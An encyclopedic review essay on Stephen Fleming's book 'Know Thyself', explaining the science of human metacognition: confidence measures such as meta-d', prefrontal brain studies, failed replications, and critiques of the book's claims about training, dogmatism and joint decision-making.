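# Stephen M. Fleming's "Know Thyself: The Science of Self-Awareness" (2021)

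## What the book says self-awareness is

*Know Thyself: The Science of Self-Awareness*, by Stephen M. Fleming, is a popular science book about how people come to know their own minds and why they often get them wrong. Fleming is a professor of cognitive neuroscience at University College London, where he leads the Metacognition Group laboratory. According to *Steve Fleming*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, he studies how behaviour and brain activity relate to subjective experience. Basic Books published the American edition on 27 April 2021. The bookseller Schweitzer lists a British edition, published by John Murray two days later and subtitled *The New Science of Self-Awareness*. The first half of the book explains how self-awareness works, and the second half covers its uses.

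Fleming mostly uses "self-awareness" to mean metacognition, or thinking about thinking, which covers monitoring, judging or steering one's own perception, memory, thought or action. In *Metacognition*, a UX Podcast interview about the book, he gives the example of a student revising for an exam who realises that she does not yet know enough and so keeps studying. Some of these judgements take a moment, as when people notice that they forgot an errand that morning, while others build up over months, as when someone begins to suspect that they need new glasses.

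Metacognition comes in two forms. Implicit metacognition is the automatic tracking of uncertainty and error, which need not be conscious. Explicit metacognition is a conscious judgement about one's own mind that a person can report to someone else. Fleming likens the two to an aircraft's autopilot, which monitors and adjusts the plane, and its pilot, who monitors and adjusts the autopilot, "except now the interaction is all taking place within a single brain" (quoted in *Leader, know thyself*, in the management magazine strategy+business). Some psychologists call the implicit form unconscious metacognition, while others reserve the word "metacognition" for conscious reflection. Fleming told UX Podcast that he regards the dispute as semantic.

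Fleming opens with the argument of Auguste Comte, the nineteenth-century French philosopher, that people cannot observe their own thinking because a thinker cannot split in two, with one half reasoning while the other watches. He answers it in the spirit of John Stuart Mill, who had objected to it at the time. A brain has many interacting parts, and some of them can track what others are doing. This removes the logical obstacle, but such tracking is not enough for self-awareness, since a car also has parts that track other parts and nobody supposes that the car knows itself. Fleming therefore has to show how simple monitoring could develop into something a person can notice and talk about.

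### From monitoring to self-awareness

The first building block is uncertainty about the senses. In a talk about the book, reported in Harvard Gazette's *It's not easy being your brain*, Fleming said that the brain sits in a dark skull and works from noisy signals, so it has to infer what is outside. When two senses disagree, it helps to know which one to trust. In a ventriloquist's act, sight places the voice in the dummy's moving mouth and hearing places it in the performer. The dummy seems to talk because the brain treats vision as the more reliable sense. To weigh its senses this way, the brain must have some estimate of how good each signal is. That estimate is about the brain's own information as well as the world, which makes it a plausible starting point for metacognition.

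The second building block is predicting what one's own actions will do and detecting errors when the prediction fails. Fleming's favourite example is the escalator. People who ride escalators often learn to shift their posture as they step on, without thinking about it. If the escalator has stopped, they make the same shift and stumble, even though they can see that it is not moving. Fleming added in the UX Podcast interview that his three-year-old son stumbled on moving escalators instead, because he had not yet learned to adjust his posture.

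Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod studied this kind of correction in an experiment. Fleming describes it in a passage that a reader, Maher Razouk, translated into Arabic for the Goodreads page of *Know Thyself*. Volunteers moved a cursor to a target on a screen without being able to see their hands. The experimenters then added small deviations to the cursor's path. The volunteers steered it back at once without realising it, and knew little about what their hands had done.

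Fleming links such corrections to the cerebellum, a structure beneath the main brain that holds about 69 billion of the brain's 85 billion neurons. One theory is that the cerebellum receives a copy of each command sent to the muscles and uses it to predict the sensory signals that should follow if the movement goes to plan. A mismatch between the expected and actual signals triggers a quick adjustment. Fleming uses the example to show that this process doesn't require awareness.

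The same logic applies beyond movement. Dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Good coffee from an unfamiliar café produces a burst, but the same coffee a month later doesn't, because the drinker expects it. On UX Podcast, Fleming also described studies in which experimenters played songbirds what sounded like mistakes in their own song. The birds' dopamine signal dropped, even though no outside reward was at stake. This matters for the theory because people often work for months without outside feedback, as when writing a book, and have to generate the error signal internally.

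In *Brain, Think on Thyself*, a 2026 BrainFacts interview, Fleming describes several stages in how this becomes conscious. Neurons tuned to different angles may disagree about the angle of a line, and the conflict lowers or raises a person's confidence in the answer. Areas of the prefrontal cortex then signal confidence in a form that applies to any task, and they continue processing evidence after the decision, as if checking whether it was right. Both of these stages seem to happen automatically. People seem to recruit a further stage, at the very front of the cortex, only when they use the confidence estimate to tell others how sure they are or to control their behaviour deliberately.

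The front of the human cortex is unusually well developed, and the book offers a rough evolutionary account of why that might matter. In the excerpt *Brains make the difference*, Fleming (2021) points out that primates pack neurons tightly. A chimpanzee's brain may weigh about the same as a cow's but will have around twice as many neurons. Humans have the largest primate brain, and much of their surplus of neurons may serve association cortex, the large regions that are not clearly sensory or motor. Fleming concedes that nobody yet knows what this means for self-awareness. Spare capacity would make a richer self-model possible, but the number of neurons doesn't explain why brains would use it that way.

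Fleming's answer to that second problem is that the final step, from monitoring to explicit self-awareness, draws on two social abilities. These are mindreading, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel, and language, which lets people share what they find. In an essay for the magazine Aeon, Fleming (2021) suggested that the need to coordinate in large groups favoured metacognition and mindreading together. Two people who can each say how sure they are can decide whose judgement to follow, and a listener who can model the speaker will know how far to trust the answer. This evolutionary account remains a conjecture, but the link with mindreading has consequences that psychologists can test.

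### Infants, children and animals

If explicit self-awareness is a late addition to older mental processes, those processes should also be found without it, for example in infants. Louise Goupil and colleagues reported in 2016 that infants of 12 and 18 months respond differently depending on their own uncertainty, and concluded that the core of metacognition is already in place in infancy. Fleming says low-level metacognition has been measured in infants as young as six months.

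It is harder to establish what the infants are doing. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, observes that an infant's uncertainty might influence its behaviour without the infant monitoring that uncertainty as such. An unsure infant can hesitate or look for help without thinking about being unsure. That reading fits the autopilot in Fleming's comparison, but it doesn't support the idea that a one-year-old has even a simple form of the pilot.

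Explicit self-knowledge comes later. Children under three or four are "notoriously bad at knowing whether they know the answer or not", Fleming said in the talk that Harvard Gazette covered. His own son would claim to know all about something, then admit under questioning that he did not. Controlled experiments by Alison Gopnik, Daniela O'Neill and their colleagues show the same weakness. Children learned what was in a drawer by seeing it, hearing about it or inferring it from a clue, and then had to say how they knew. Four-year-olds could mostly do this, but three-year-olds often said they had seen an object when somebody had only told them about it. They made similar mistakes about how another person had found out.

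Studies of animals face the same difficulty as studies of infants. A common test lets the animal decline a trial. An animal that mostly declines trials it would have failed appears to be tracking its own chance of success, but it could also have learned simply to avoid stimuli that feel difficult. According to Brain Science's podcast summary *Stephen Fleming*, Fleming thinks explicit metacognition may be unique to humans, though other species share its building blocks. Hachette Book Group's *Know Thyself* page makes a stronger claim, that neither other animals nor the artificial intelligence of the day has metacognition in its most refined forms. The songbird and escalator examples can support the claim about shared building blocks, but the claim about uniqueness rests more on the lack of a convincing test, since an animal cannot report what it thinks of its own thinking.

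If self-awareness has a social origin, we would also expect it to differ between societies. Fleming described a preliminary study with colleagues in China in which Chinese participants showed better metacognition than British ones. Harvard Gazette presents this as a finding about collectivist and individualist societies, but two countries are too few to support that, because China and Britain also differ in schooling and many other ways. David Wineberg's Goodreads review of the book mentions societies where custom forbids asking about other people's feelings, and where self-awareness reportedly develops later and more weakly. That would fit Fleming's view, although people in those societies might equally be less willing to talk about themselves.

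### Three accounts of self-knowledge

Because Fleming links self-awareness with mindreading, he leans towards Gilbert Ryle's view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that people find out about themselves by much the same methods as they find out about others. A speaker with a racing heart, for example, may conclude that she is anxious when she is excited, and sports coaches make use of this ambiguity. Ryle was opposing the traditional view that people have privileged access to their own minds. René Descartes thought that he could perceive nothing more easily or more clearly than his own mind, and it does seem odd to tell someone who feels sad that they are mistaken.

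The philosopher Peter Carruthers has developed the most detailed modern version of Ryle's idea, which he calls the interpretive-sensory access theory. It holds that people never observe their own beliefs, decisions or other attitudes directly. They infer them from sensory evidence, using the same mindreading faculty they use to interpret other people. The evidence includes their behaviour and circumstances, as well as inner speech and mental images, which only they can perceive. If the theory is right, damage to mindreading should also damage self-knowledge, and cues that would mislead an onlooker about someone's attitudes should mislead that person too.

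Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich think this account overcomplicates a simple task. In *Reading One's Own Mind*, they divide mindreading into detecting a mental state and reasoning about it. They propose a separate monitoring mechanism for detecting one's own beliefs. It copies a belief, such as "it is raining", inserts the copy into "I believe that ...", and stores the result as a new belief. A similar process detects desires and intentions. Because the mechanism needs no theory of how minds work, it can be innate and can start early in childhood, well before a child understands other people's beliefs.

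Nichols and Stich's main argument against the inferential view is that people can sit still and report what they are thinking. Volunteers asked to multiply 36 by 24 while thinking aloud describe steps that match a formal analysis of the problem, and there is hardly any behaviour from which they could have inferred those steps. An inferential theorist could reply that the mindreading faculty also has access to the thoughts themselves, but Nichols and Stich ask what it would then have left to infer. Carruthers answers that inner speech and imagery provide private evidence without giving direct access to the underlying thought. He then has to explain why some people report thoughts with no words or images. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt collected such reports by having volunteers carry a beeper and describe whatever was in their minds when it sounded. Carruthers replies that the volunteers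 probably forgot fleeting images, or had them just before or after the beep. That may be right, but it is hard to see what report could count against it.

Errors about oneself only partly settle the matter. In one experiment, people tolerated stronger electric shocks after taking a placebo that they were told would cause palpitations, and most then denied that the pill had made any difference. This is hard to reconcile with unlimited privileged access to one's own mind. Nichols and Stich can explain it, because working out why one did something is reasoning, and on their account people reason about themselves with the same theory of mind that they apply to others. The metacognitive illusions Fleming catalogues are therefore stronger evidence against Descartes than against Nichols and Stich.

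Autism offers a sharper test, because autistic people often find mindreading difficult. Rimkevičius reviews a 2019 study by Nicholson, Carruthers and colleagues, in which participants who were better at mindreading also did better on explicit metacognition tasks, whether or not they were autistic. Performance on implicit tasks was related to neither, and autistic participants did as well on these as the others. Fleming cites a larger study from his own group, led by Elisa van der Plas, of more than 450 people. Those who were better at following the feelings of characters in simple animations also had confidence that tracked their accuracy more closely, and they relied more on cues such as how long they had taken to answer. Fleming and Anthony Vaccaro also combined published brain scans and found that metacognition and mindreading activate overlapping parts of the medial prefrontal cortex.

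This evidence favours a link between explicit metacognition and mindreading, as Fleming and Carruthers expected, but it doesn't refute the separate mechanism that Nichols and Stich proposed. Their mechanism detects that a person holds a belief, whereas a confidence task requires judging whether the belief is likely to be correct, which looks more like reasoning. The correlations between people could also arise because some third ability helps with both metacognition and mindreading. Dual-task experiments test the cause more directly by having a volunteer judge her own answers while a second task occupies her mindreading. If Carruthers is right, her self-judgements should worsen more than they would under an equally demanding task that doesn't involve minds. A monitoring mechanism that only copies beliefs should be unaffected, though Nichols and Stich could still allow for some decline when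 the volunteer has to reason about her answers.

Some cases are hard for both camps to explain. One neurological patient made inappropriate movements with both hands, but denied intending the left hand's movements and said the right hand's were intended. The denial is puzzling if the patient's faculty for self-interpretation was intact, but if it was broken, it is puzzling that the patient could claim the right hand's movements. Rimkevičius, who defends Carruthers, admits that the case is difficult and points out that a damaged monitoring mechanism would explain it no better.

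The implicit results from the autism study are a bigger problem for Fleming than the explicit ones. Nicholson and colleagues suspect that the implicit tasks measure ordinary decision-making and no knowledge of one's own mind. If so, the dispute over whether to call the lower layer metacognition is also about whether infants and animals have a simple version of human self-awareness or only some of what it is built from. Fleming's theory could survive either answer, because explicit self-awareness may vary independently of the lower layer even if it depends on it. But he would then have to explain what explicit self-awareness takes from the lower layer, and the lack of any correlation between the two kinds of task makes that harder.

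## How confidence is measured, modelled and traced in the brain

Most laboratory evidence on explicit metacognition comes from one kind of experiment. A volunteer makes hundreds of simple two-way choices, such as whether a striped patch on a screen tilts left or right. After each choice, she rates how confident she is that it was correct. The experimenter can adjust the difficulty and knows the right answer on every trial, so measuring the volunteer's accuracy doesn't depend on her own report.

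Researchers use confidence ratings to measure metacognitive bias, which is how high the ratings are overall, and metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Someone who reports high confidence on every trial has a strong bias and no sensitivity, even if she is usually right.

Raw sensitivity is hard to compare between people because it rises with skill at the task. A volunteer who sees the patches clearly makes few errors, mostly on trials where her impression was weak, so her confidence can more easily separate errors from successes. Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, argued that existing measures were inadequate because task skill and a habit of favouring one answer both distorted them. Their replacement, meta-d', comes from signal detection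 theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence.

The theory assumes that each stimulus produces an internal reading on a scale, with some random noise. Readings from left-tilted patches cluster around one value and readings from right-tilted patches around another, and the two clusters overlap. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations of the noise, is d' (pronounced "d-prime"). It measures how well the person can tell the stimuli apart:

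d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of right-tilted patches that she calls "right", F is the share of left-tilted patches that she calls "right", and z converts a proportion into standard deviations. If she is correct 75% of the time and favours neither answer, H is 0.75 and F is 0.25, so d' is 0.674 + 0.674, or about 1.35.

An ideal rater would base her confidence on how far each reading fell from the boundary between "left" and "right", so for any d' the theory predicts how well confidence could separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Meta-d' is the d' that an ideal rater would need to produce the volunteer's actual ratings. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives metacognitive efficiency. A ratio of 1 means that the volunteer's confidence is as informative as the theory predicts from her choices, and a ratio of 0 means that it carries no information about whether she was correct.

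Suppose Ana and Ben each get 75 of 100 trials right without favouring either answer, and each reports high confidence on 60 trials. The table compares them with an ideal rater who has the same d' and also reports high confidence on 60 trials.

| | Ana | Ben | Ideal rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence on the 75 right trials | 50 | 45 | about 51 |
| High confidence on the 25 wrong trials | 10 | 15 | about 9 |
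| d' | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| meta-d' | 1.17 | 0 | 1.35 |
| Efficiency (meta-d'/d') | 0.86 | 0 | 1 |

Ana and Ben have the same accuracy and bias. Ben reports high confidence on 60% of his right answers and 60% of his wrong ones, so his ratings, unlike Ana's, would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

### How people can tell that they have made a mistake

The ratio describes how good someone's confidence is, but not how they form it. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, Fleming and Daw (2017) define confidence as the probability that an action was correct, given the action and the evidence available when judging it. They compare several models of where that evidence comes from.

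In the simplest model, choice and confidence both depend on the same noisy reading of the evidence. Suppose a volunteer judges whether dots on a screen are moving left or right, and the two directions are equally likely. Her readings average +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. She answers "right" when her reading, x, is above zero and "left" when it is below. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the dots moved right is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), so a reading of +0.5 makes her 73% confident. Because she always chooses the more probable direction, her confidence in her answer never falls below 50%, and she can never conclude that she was probably wrong.

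People can recognise their own mistakes, often very quickly. Electrodes on the scalp pick up a signal called the error-related negativity around the moment someone presses the wrong key. One way for a model of confidence to account for this is to let evidence keep arriving after the choice. Suppose a volunteer answers that the dots moved right on a reading of +0.5, then gets a second reading of −1.5, which brings the total to −1. The probability that the dots moved right drops to 12%, so she can be 88% sure that she made a mistake.

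Fleming and Daw's own model is more general. The choice and the confidence draw on separate readings, which are correlated because both come from the same stimulus. When the volunteer judges her answer, she no longer has the reading behind it, but she knows what she did and can use that as a clue:

P(direction | confidence reading, action) ∝ P(direction | confidence reading) × P(action | confidence reading, direction)

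The simpler models leave out the last term. In one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, a confidence reading of exactly zero favours neither direction, but confidence is still around 70% because the volunteer also knows that her choices are usually right.

The same equation would apply to an onlooker who watches someone else choose and sees the screen herself. This makes precise Ryle's idea that people learn about themselves much as they learn about others. Although the two calculations match, the brain could use separate mechanisms for them.

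The model also accounts for differences between people. Noise in the confidence reading lowers sensitivity. A confidence reading that adds good new information can push efficiency above 1. Fleming and Daw say this happens routinely in experiments, but the single-reading model does not allow it. People become over- or underconfident when they misjudge how noisy their own readings are. If the two readings are equally noisy and perfectly correlated, the model reduces to the single-reading version and the volunteer can no longer detect her errors.

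Error detection alone doesn't show that people have separate readings, because late-arriving evidence also explains it. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, Van den Berg and colleagues (2016) could explain volunteers' revised answers by assuming that the process behind the first choice continued after it. They urged caution in interpreting gaps between confidence and accuracy, because processing delays can create them.

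A better test is whether making a choice changes the confidence that follows. Fleming and Daw predicted that people who choose first and then rate their confidence would show higher sensitivity and lower confidence than people who rate first. An anagram experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues found the difference in sensitivity, but the drop in confidence was not statistically significant. People who choose first may have longer to think before they rate, so evidence they gather after choosing could explain some of their higher sensitivity.

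### What the prefrontal cortex contributes

In *Relating Introspective Accuracy to Individual Differences in Brain Structure* (2010), Fleming, Weil and colleagues looked for a physical difference between the brains of people with good and poor metacognition. Thirty-two healthy volunteers saw two displays of six striped patches and chose the display in which one patch stood out. They then rated their confidence from one to six. The computer kept adjusting the contrast so that everyone stayed close to 71% correct. The researchers scored how well each person's confidence tracked their accuracy, on a scale from 0.5 (uninformative ratings) to 1. Scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.75, although accuracy hardly varied.

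Volunteers with higher metacognitive sensitivity tended to have more grey matter in the right anterior prefrontal cortex. Grey matter there was unrelated to how well they did the task or how confident they were overall. Sensitivity was also related to white matter in the part of the corpus callosum that connects the front of the brain's two halves. The researchers pointed out that a correlation could not show whether brain structure causes good metacognition, and that practice might have shaped the anatomy. With only 32 people, a correlation had to be strong to remain significant after correction for testing the whole brain, and correlations that pass such a strict test in a small sample tend to be overestimates.

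Brain damage offers a better test of cause. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* (Fleming, Ryu and colleagues, 2014) compared seven patients who had lost anterior prefrontal tissue to surgery, 11 patients with temporal lobe damage and 19 healthy people. In one task, participants judged which of two circles held more dots. In the other, they picked out words from a list they had studied. The groups were about equally accurate and confident. But on the dot task, the prefrontal patients' average efficiency was 0.46, against 0.84 for the temporal lobe patients and 0.88 for the healthy group. On the memory task, the prefrontal patients averaged 1.04, close to ideal.

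This is stronger evidence than the grey matter study, because the patients' confidence tracked their accuracy poorly even though both were normal on average. But there were only seven patients, and their damage extended beyond the anterior prefrontal cortex. Their difference from the temporal lobe patients was also borderline, significant on one statistical test and just short of significance on another. Fleming and colleagues acknowledged that the dot task might demand more of metacognition than the memory task, in which case mild damage to a single shared system could produce the same results. Ruling that out would require patients with the opposite pattern, whose metacognition was poor for memory but normal for perception.

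In *Neural mediators of changes of mind about perceptual decisions* (2018), Fleming, van der Putten and Daw examined how confidence changes within a single trial. They scanned 22 people who judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. After each choice, the volunteers saw more dots moving in the same direction, then rated from 0% to 100% the chance that their first answer was correct. Stronger new motion raised their confidence after right answers and lowered it after wrong ones. They changed their minds, giving ratings below 50%, on about 18% of trials with strong new motion and 15% with weak new motion.

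Confidence often rises with expected reward, so brain activity that appears to track one may be tracking the other. To separate them, the researchers paid volunteers for accurate ratings, so it was worth reporting low confidence after a mistake. Activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex, further back in the frontal lobe, tracked the new evidence. As the motion got stronger, activity there rose after errors and fell after correct choices. Activity in the lateral anterior prefrontal cortex statistically accounted for part of the link between that evidence and the final rating, and didn't track reward. The pattern disappeared when the researchers reversed the direction of the analysis, but the findings are still correlational.

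Later work supports this outline but not every detail. *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) also links changes of mind to the medial frontal lobe, as well as to parietal areas, but places confidence monitoring in the medial anterior prefrontal cortex.

### Failed replications and unreliable scores

If the prefrontal cortex is necessary for accurate confidence, briefly disrupting it should make confidence less accurate. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues reported that applying rapid magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the anterior region, reduced volunteers' metacognitive sensitivity without changing their task accuracy.

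Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues (2017), in *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex*, twice failed to reproduce the result. For the first experiment, they recruited 90 people and analysed 53, in five groups that received pulses at different sites. None of the groups that received prefrontal or parietal pulses did significantly worse than the control group, which received pulses at the top of the head. Of the 17 volunteers with usable data in the second experiment, ten changed little after prefrontal stimulation, three got worse and four got better. Across both experiments, the data were about three times as likely if stimulation had no effect as if it had the effect Rounis reported.

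Bor and colleagues doubted the statistics in Rounis's original study. Converting a proportion to standard deviations gives extreme values when the proportion is close to 0 or 1, and 13 of Rounis's 20 volunteers had such proportions in at least one block of trials. Bor and colleagues had excluded volunteers with such data from their own analysis. When they included these volunteers, they also found a significant effect, but mostly because the control group unexpectedly improved.

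This seriously weakens the 2010 stimulation result, but it is weaker evidence about the anterior prefrontal cortex, since the pulses went to a neighbouring region. Bor and colleagues also acknowledged that safe levels of stimulation might be too weak to affect metacognition. In a later reply to critics, *Response to Ruby et al*, they said they had never denied the other evidence for a prefrontal role, including the lesion studies. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* (2020) reports a positive result from lateral prefrontal stimulation, using each volunteer's brain scan to aim the pulses, whereas Bor and colleagues had aimed by measuring five centimetres forward from the spot that controls hand movement. In *Prefrontal-Parietal-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness* (2022), Martin, Lane and Hsu still judged the stimulation evidence inconsistent and registered a plan for further experiments.

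The measures are a more general problem. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures of metacognition on six existing datasets. To check that they measured metacognition at all, he altered a small share of trials, lowering the confidence ratings on right answers and raising them on wrong ones. All 17 scores fell, as they should. The ratio meta-d'/d' removed most of the influence of task difficulty, whereas subtracting d' from meta-d' overcorrected for it.

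The ratio was unreliable when Rahnev compared one group of 70 people across different days. Test-retest reliability, which would be 1 if people's scores kept exactly the same pattern from day to day, was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400. Average confidence, by contrast, had a reliability above 0.86 however many trials he used. A person's bias therefore looks like a stable trait, but it is much less clear that efficiency is one, at least as researchers currently measure it.

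The ratio can be fragile. If one of Ana's high-confidence ratings had fallen on a right answer instead of a wrong one, her efficiency would have risen from 0.86 to about 1.03. More trials help, but noise still hides real relationships. If efficiency and the size of some brain region truly correlated at 0.30, and efficiency had a reliability of 0.42, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of only about 0.19, even with perfect brain measurements. They would need around 200 people for a good chance of detecting it. The grey matter study used a different score, which Rahnev found somewhat more reliable than the ratio, but 32 people is still a small sample for detecting a correlation of this size. Later results have been mixed. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a 2023 review, cites one study that linked poor metacognition to reduced prefrontal grey matter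 in people with substance use disorder, and another that found no such link in psychosis.

Low reliability also weakens the evidence that metacognition has little to do with intelligence. In the lesion study, people with higher IQs did better on the memory task (a correlation of 0.51), but IQ had no detectable relationship with efficiency. Bor and colleagues found no correlation between IQ and any of their three measures of metacognition in about 40 people. These results make it unlikely that metacognition and intelligence are the same thing, but noisy scores from so few people would probably miss a modest relationship. Bor and colleagues considered the question open, partly because their higher-IQ volunteers were shown fainter, harder stimuli.

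Fleming has moved away from comparing people's brains. In a Knowable Magazine interview republished by BrainFacts, he said researchers had realised the approach was "limited", and the field now looks at how brain activity varies with one person's confidence from trial to trial. This suits the measures better, because a score too unstable to rank people can still show what changes within a person.

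It also fits Fleming's staged account, in which the brain tracks confidence automatically before the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, becomes involved in deliberate reports. The 2018 scans are consistent with much of this, since medial frontal activity followed the new evidence and activity further forward was linked to the final rating. But the volunteers gave a rating on every trial, so the experiment can't show that the frontopolar cortex becomes involved only when someone has to report. Testing that would require comparing trials with and without a rating.

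The results from the lesion patients are harder to explain. If the frontopolar cortex helps people report confidence of every kind, damage there should have impaired the patients' confidence ratings for memory as well as perception. Fleming and colleagues suggested that the brain may have separate networks for the two, or that the patients' metacognition for memory had recovered by the time of testing, at least six months after surgery. Only the second suggestion is compatible with a final stage that serves every kind of judgement. Testing patients soon after surgery could help to decide between the two explanations.

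## The book's practical claims and what reviewers made of them

The second half of *Know Thyself* applies this research to education, politics, law and leadership, and academic reviewers welcomed the attempt. Christian Ruff, in Science, praised "an admirably coherent narrative" and agreed that a better understanding of self-awareness would help with many social problems. Michael David, in Cognitive Neuropsychiatry, thought the book would interest both scientists and the general public, and liked how Fleming builds up concepts layer by layer. Joshua Rothman drew on it in The New Yorker for the idea that a rational person has to practise metacognition. Hachette Book Group's page quotes all three, but publishers choose favourable lines, and in the line quoted from him Rothman borrows a definition without judging the evidence behind it.

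### What critics found missing

Ruff also objected that the book leaves out how people monitor their emotions. The omission partly follows from the method, which compares a volunteer's confidence with a known right answer, and researchers have no such answer for whether she is really sad. Fleming's group has since studied anxiety, but mainly through anxious people's judgments of their performance on simple tasks, which don't show how well they know what they feel.

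Gianfranco Pecchinenda, in *Come essere incerti*, an essay in the Italian monthly EXagere, calls Fleming's trust in quantitative models the most interesting part of his approach and perhaps the most debatable. Fleming relies on them, Pecchinenda explains, because people with poor metacognition are unlikely to know that they have it, so researchers can't simply ask them. That is a good reason, but the models only suit questions with a checkable answer, and some of the book's most striking material concerns why people act as they do. In one experiment, described in a reader's summary on Goodreads, shoppers explained why they preferred a jam they had just rejected, unaware that the experimenters had switched the samples. A score for how well confidence tracks accuracy would not reveal that kind of mistake.

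Such cases raise a question about responsibility, since it seems odd to hold people accountable for reasons they may have invented. According to Pecchinenda, Fleming replies that people's sense of what they are doing is accurate enough for most purposes, and that responsibility resembles money, which has value because people agree that it does. This is a philosophical position, and the quantitative models do little to support it.

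Max, a Goodreads reviewer who was writing a thesis in the field, thought Fleming concentrated on monitoring and neglected control, meaning how people use their self-judgements to steer what they do. The book does say something about control, including a warning, mentioned in David Wineberg's review, that golfers and pianists should not scrutinise themselves in the middle of a well-practised movement. *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* (2020), a paper from Fleming's group, reports that more dogmatic people looked for less information when they were unsure, based on samples of 370 and 364 Americans.

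Still, Max has a point, because monitoring does not reliably predict control. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) examined whether people set reminders during a memory task. Those with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident in their memory, but the number of reminders they set did not differ significantly. More compulsive people set fewer, and overconfidence explained only part of the gap.

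Other readers wanted more practical help. Wineberg called metacognition "a science in search of a mission", and Mitch Olson complained that the book had not given him a single tool for everyday life. John Ferngrove, on the same Goodreads page, thought the implications for human affairs were pervasive. Wineberg's complaint that the list of uses is very short seems unfair. The book discusses juries, political argument and leadership, and it advises students to explain a topic to someone else to expose gaps in their own knowledge. The strength of the evidence for these uses matters more, and Max complained that popular science books, including this one, too rarely report effect sizes.

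### Training metacognition

Fleming thinks that people can improve their metacognition well into adulthood, and he told BrainFacts that schools would be the obvious place to teach it. The main experimental support from his own group is *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019). Volunteers working online judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They did 270 trials in each of eight sessions, with the difficulty adjusted to keep them about 75% correct. After every 27 trials they received points, which for 29 volunteers depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy and for the other 32 on the difficulty level they had reached.

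The scoring rule converted the four ratings into probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Each trial then earned:

score = 1 − (accuracy − stated probability)²

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a maximally confident answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong. After training, the first group's scores rose on both the brightness task and a memory task it had not practised. The second group's scores fell.

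People can raise this score without gaining any insight. Someone who is right 75% of the time and always gives a rating of 2 will average 0.64. If she switches to always giving a 3, her average rises to 0.81, although her ratings still don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The trained volunteers did become more confident, mostly in the first session.

Metacognitive efficiency, a measure designed to be independent of overall confidence, also rose in the trained group, gradually over the eight sessions. When Carpenter and colleagues simulated a general rise in confidence alone, efficiency fell, so the volunteers seem to have learned something about which of their brightness judgements to trust. On the memory task, the data were inconclusive about whether efficiency had improved, so higher confidence may account for much of the gain there.

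Other research leaves both explanations open. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence* (2024), manipulated feedback on one task changed people's confidence on another without changing their accuracy. But *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* (2020) found that metacognitive efficiency is partly shared across tasks, which makes it more plausible that real insight could carry over.

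It would be premature to build a school curriculum on this. Only 61 of the 102 people who began the training study were in the final analysis, and the researchers tested them only once afterwards, so nobody knows how long the gains lasted. Earlier attempts at training had produced mixed results. *Metacognition: ideas and insights from neuro- and educational sciences*, a 2021 review, cites several studies that found improvements in metacognition, but notes that training in cognitive control has mostly had weak and short-lived effects.

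### Dogmatism

The claim about dogmatism rests on much larger samples. Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming (2018), in *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs*, asked Americans to judge which of two flickering squares held more dots and then to rate their confidence. The volunteers also filled in questionnaires about their politics, how rigid their beliefs were and how well they tolerated opposing views. People at both political extremes tended to be more dogmatic.

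Among 381 people, the more dogmatic ones had slightly lower metacognitive sensitivity, with a standardised association of −0.12. They were no worse at the dot task and no more confident overall. The researchers repeated the study with 417 new people and found an association of −0.13. When volunteers who had chosen wrongly saw extra dots, the more dogmatic ones also lowered their confidence less. Loyalty to a cause is an unlikely explanation, since few people have a political stake in counting dots.

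But the effect is tiny. Dogmatism and sensitivity shared between 1% and 1.4% of their variation. If we treat the association as a simple correlation of 0.12, about 54% of people with below-average sensitivity would be more dogmatic than average, compared with 46% of everyone else, which is too small a difference to pick out a dogmatic person. Rollwage and colleagues acknowledge the small effects and suggest that the link may be stronger for the kinds of reasoning that political beliefs involve. That is possible, and noisy scores from only 60 trials would also tend to make the link look weaker than it is, but the study doesn't show a stronger link.

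Max's complaint about effect sizes matters most here. A summary of the book on Goodreads presents the finding as a reason arguing about politics online feels like shouting at a brick wall, which is far more than the data can support. Fleming was more careful, telling BrainFacts that a lack of metacognition is far from the only reason for polarisation.

### Pairs, witnesses and leaders

Bahrami and colleagues reported in 2010 that two people who tell each other how sure they are can make better decisions than either would alone. According to the Goodreads summary, volunteers judged which of two flashes was brighter, and pairs who disagreed had to settle on a joint answer. Even the worst pair did better than the best individual, according to the same summary. That can't be a general rule, since two people who are both guessing will not beat an expert by discussing their answers.

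The signal detection theory used to measure confidence predicts that sharing confidence will help when two people are about equally accurate, or when the less accurate one's stated confidence reflects how unreliable he is. Suppose two people are each right 75% of the time, their errors are independent, and they go with whoever is more confident. In theory, they will be right about 83% of the time. If one of them is right only 58% of the time but makes no allowance for this when saying how sure he is, the pair will be right about 73% of the time, which is worse than the better member alone. If he does make allowance for it, the pair will be right about 76% of the time.

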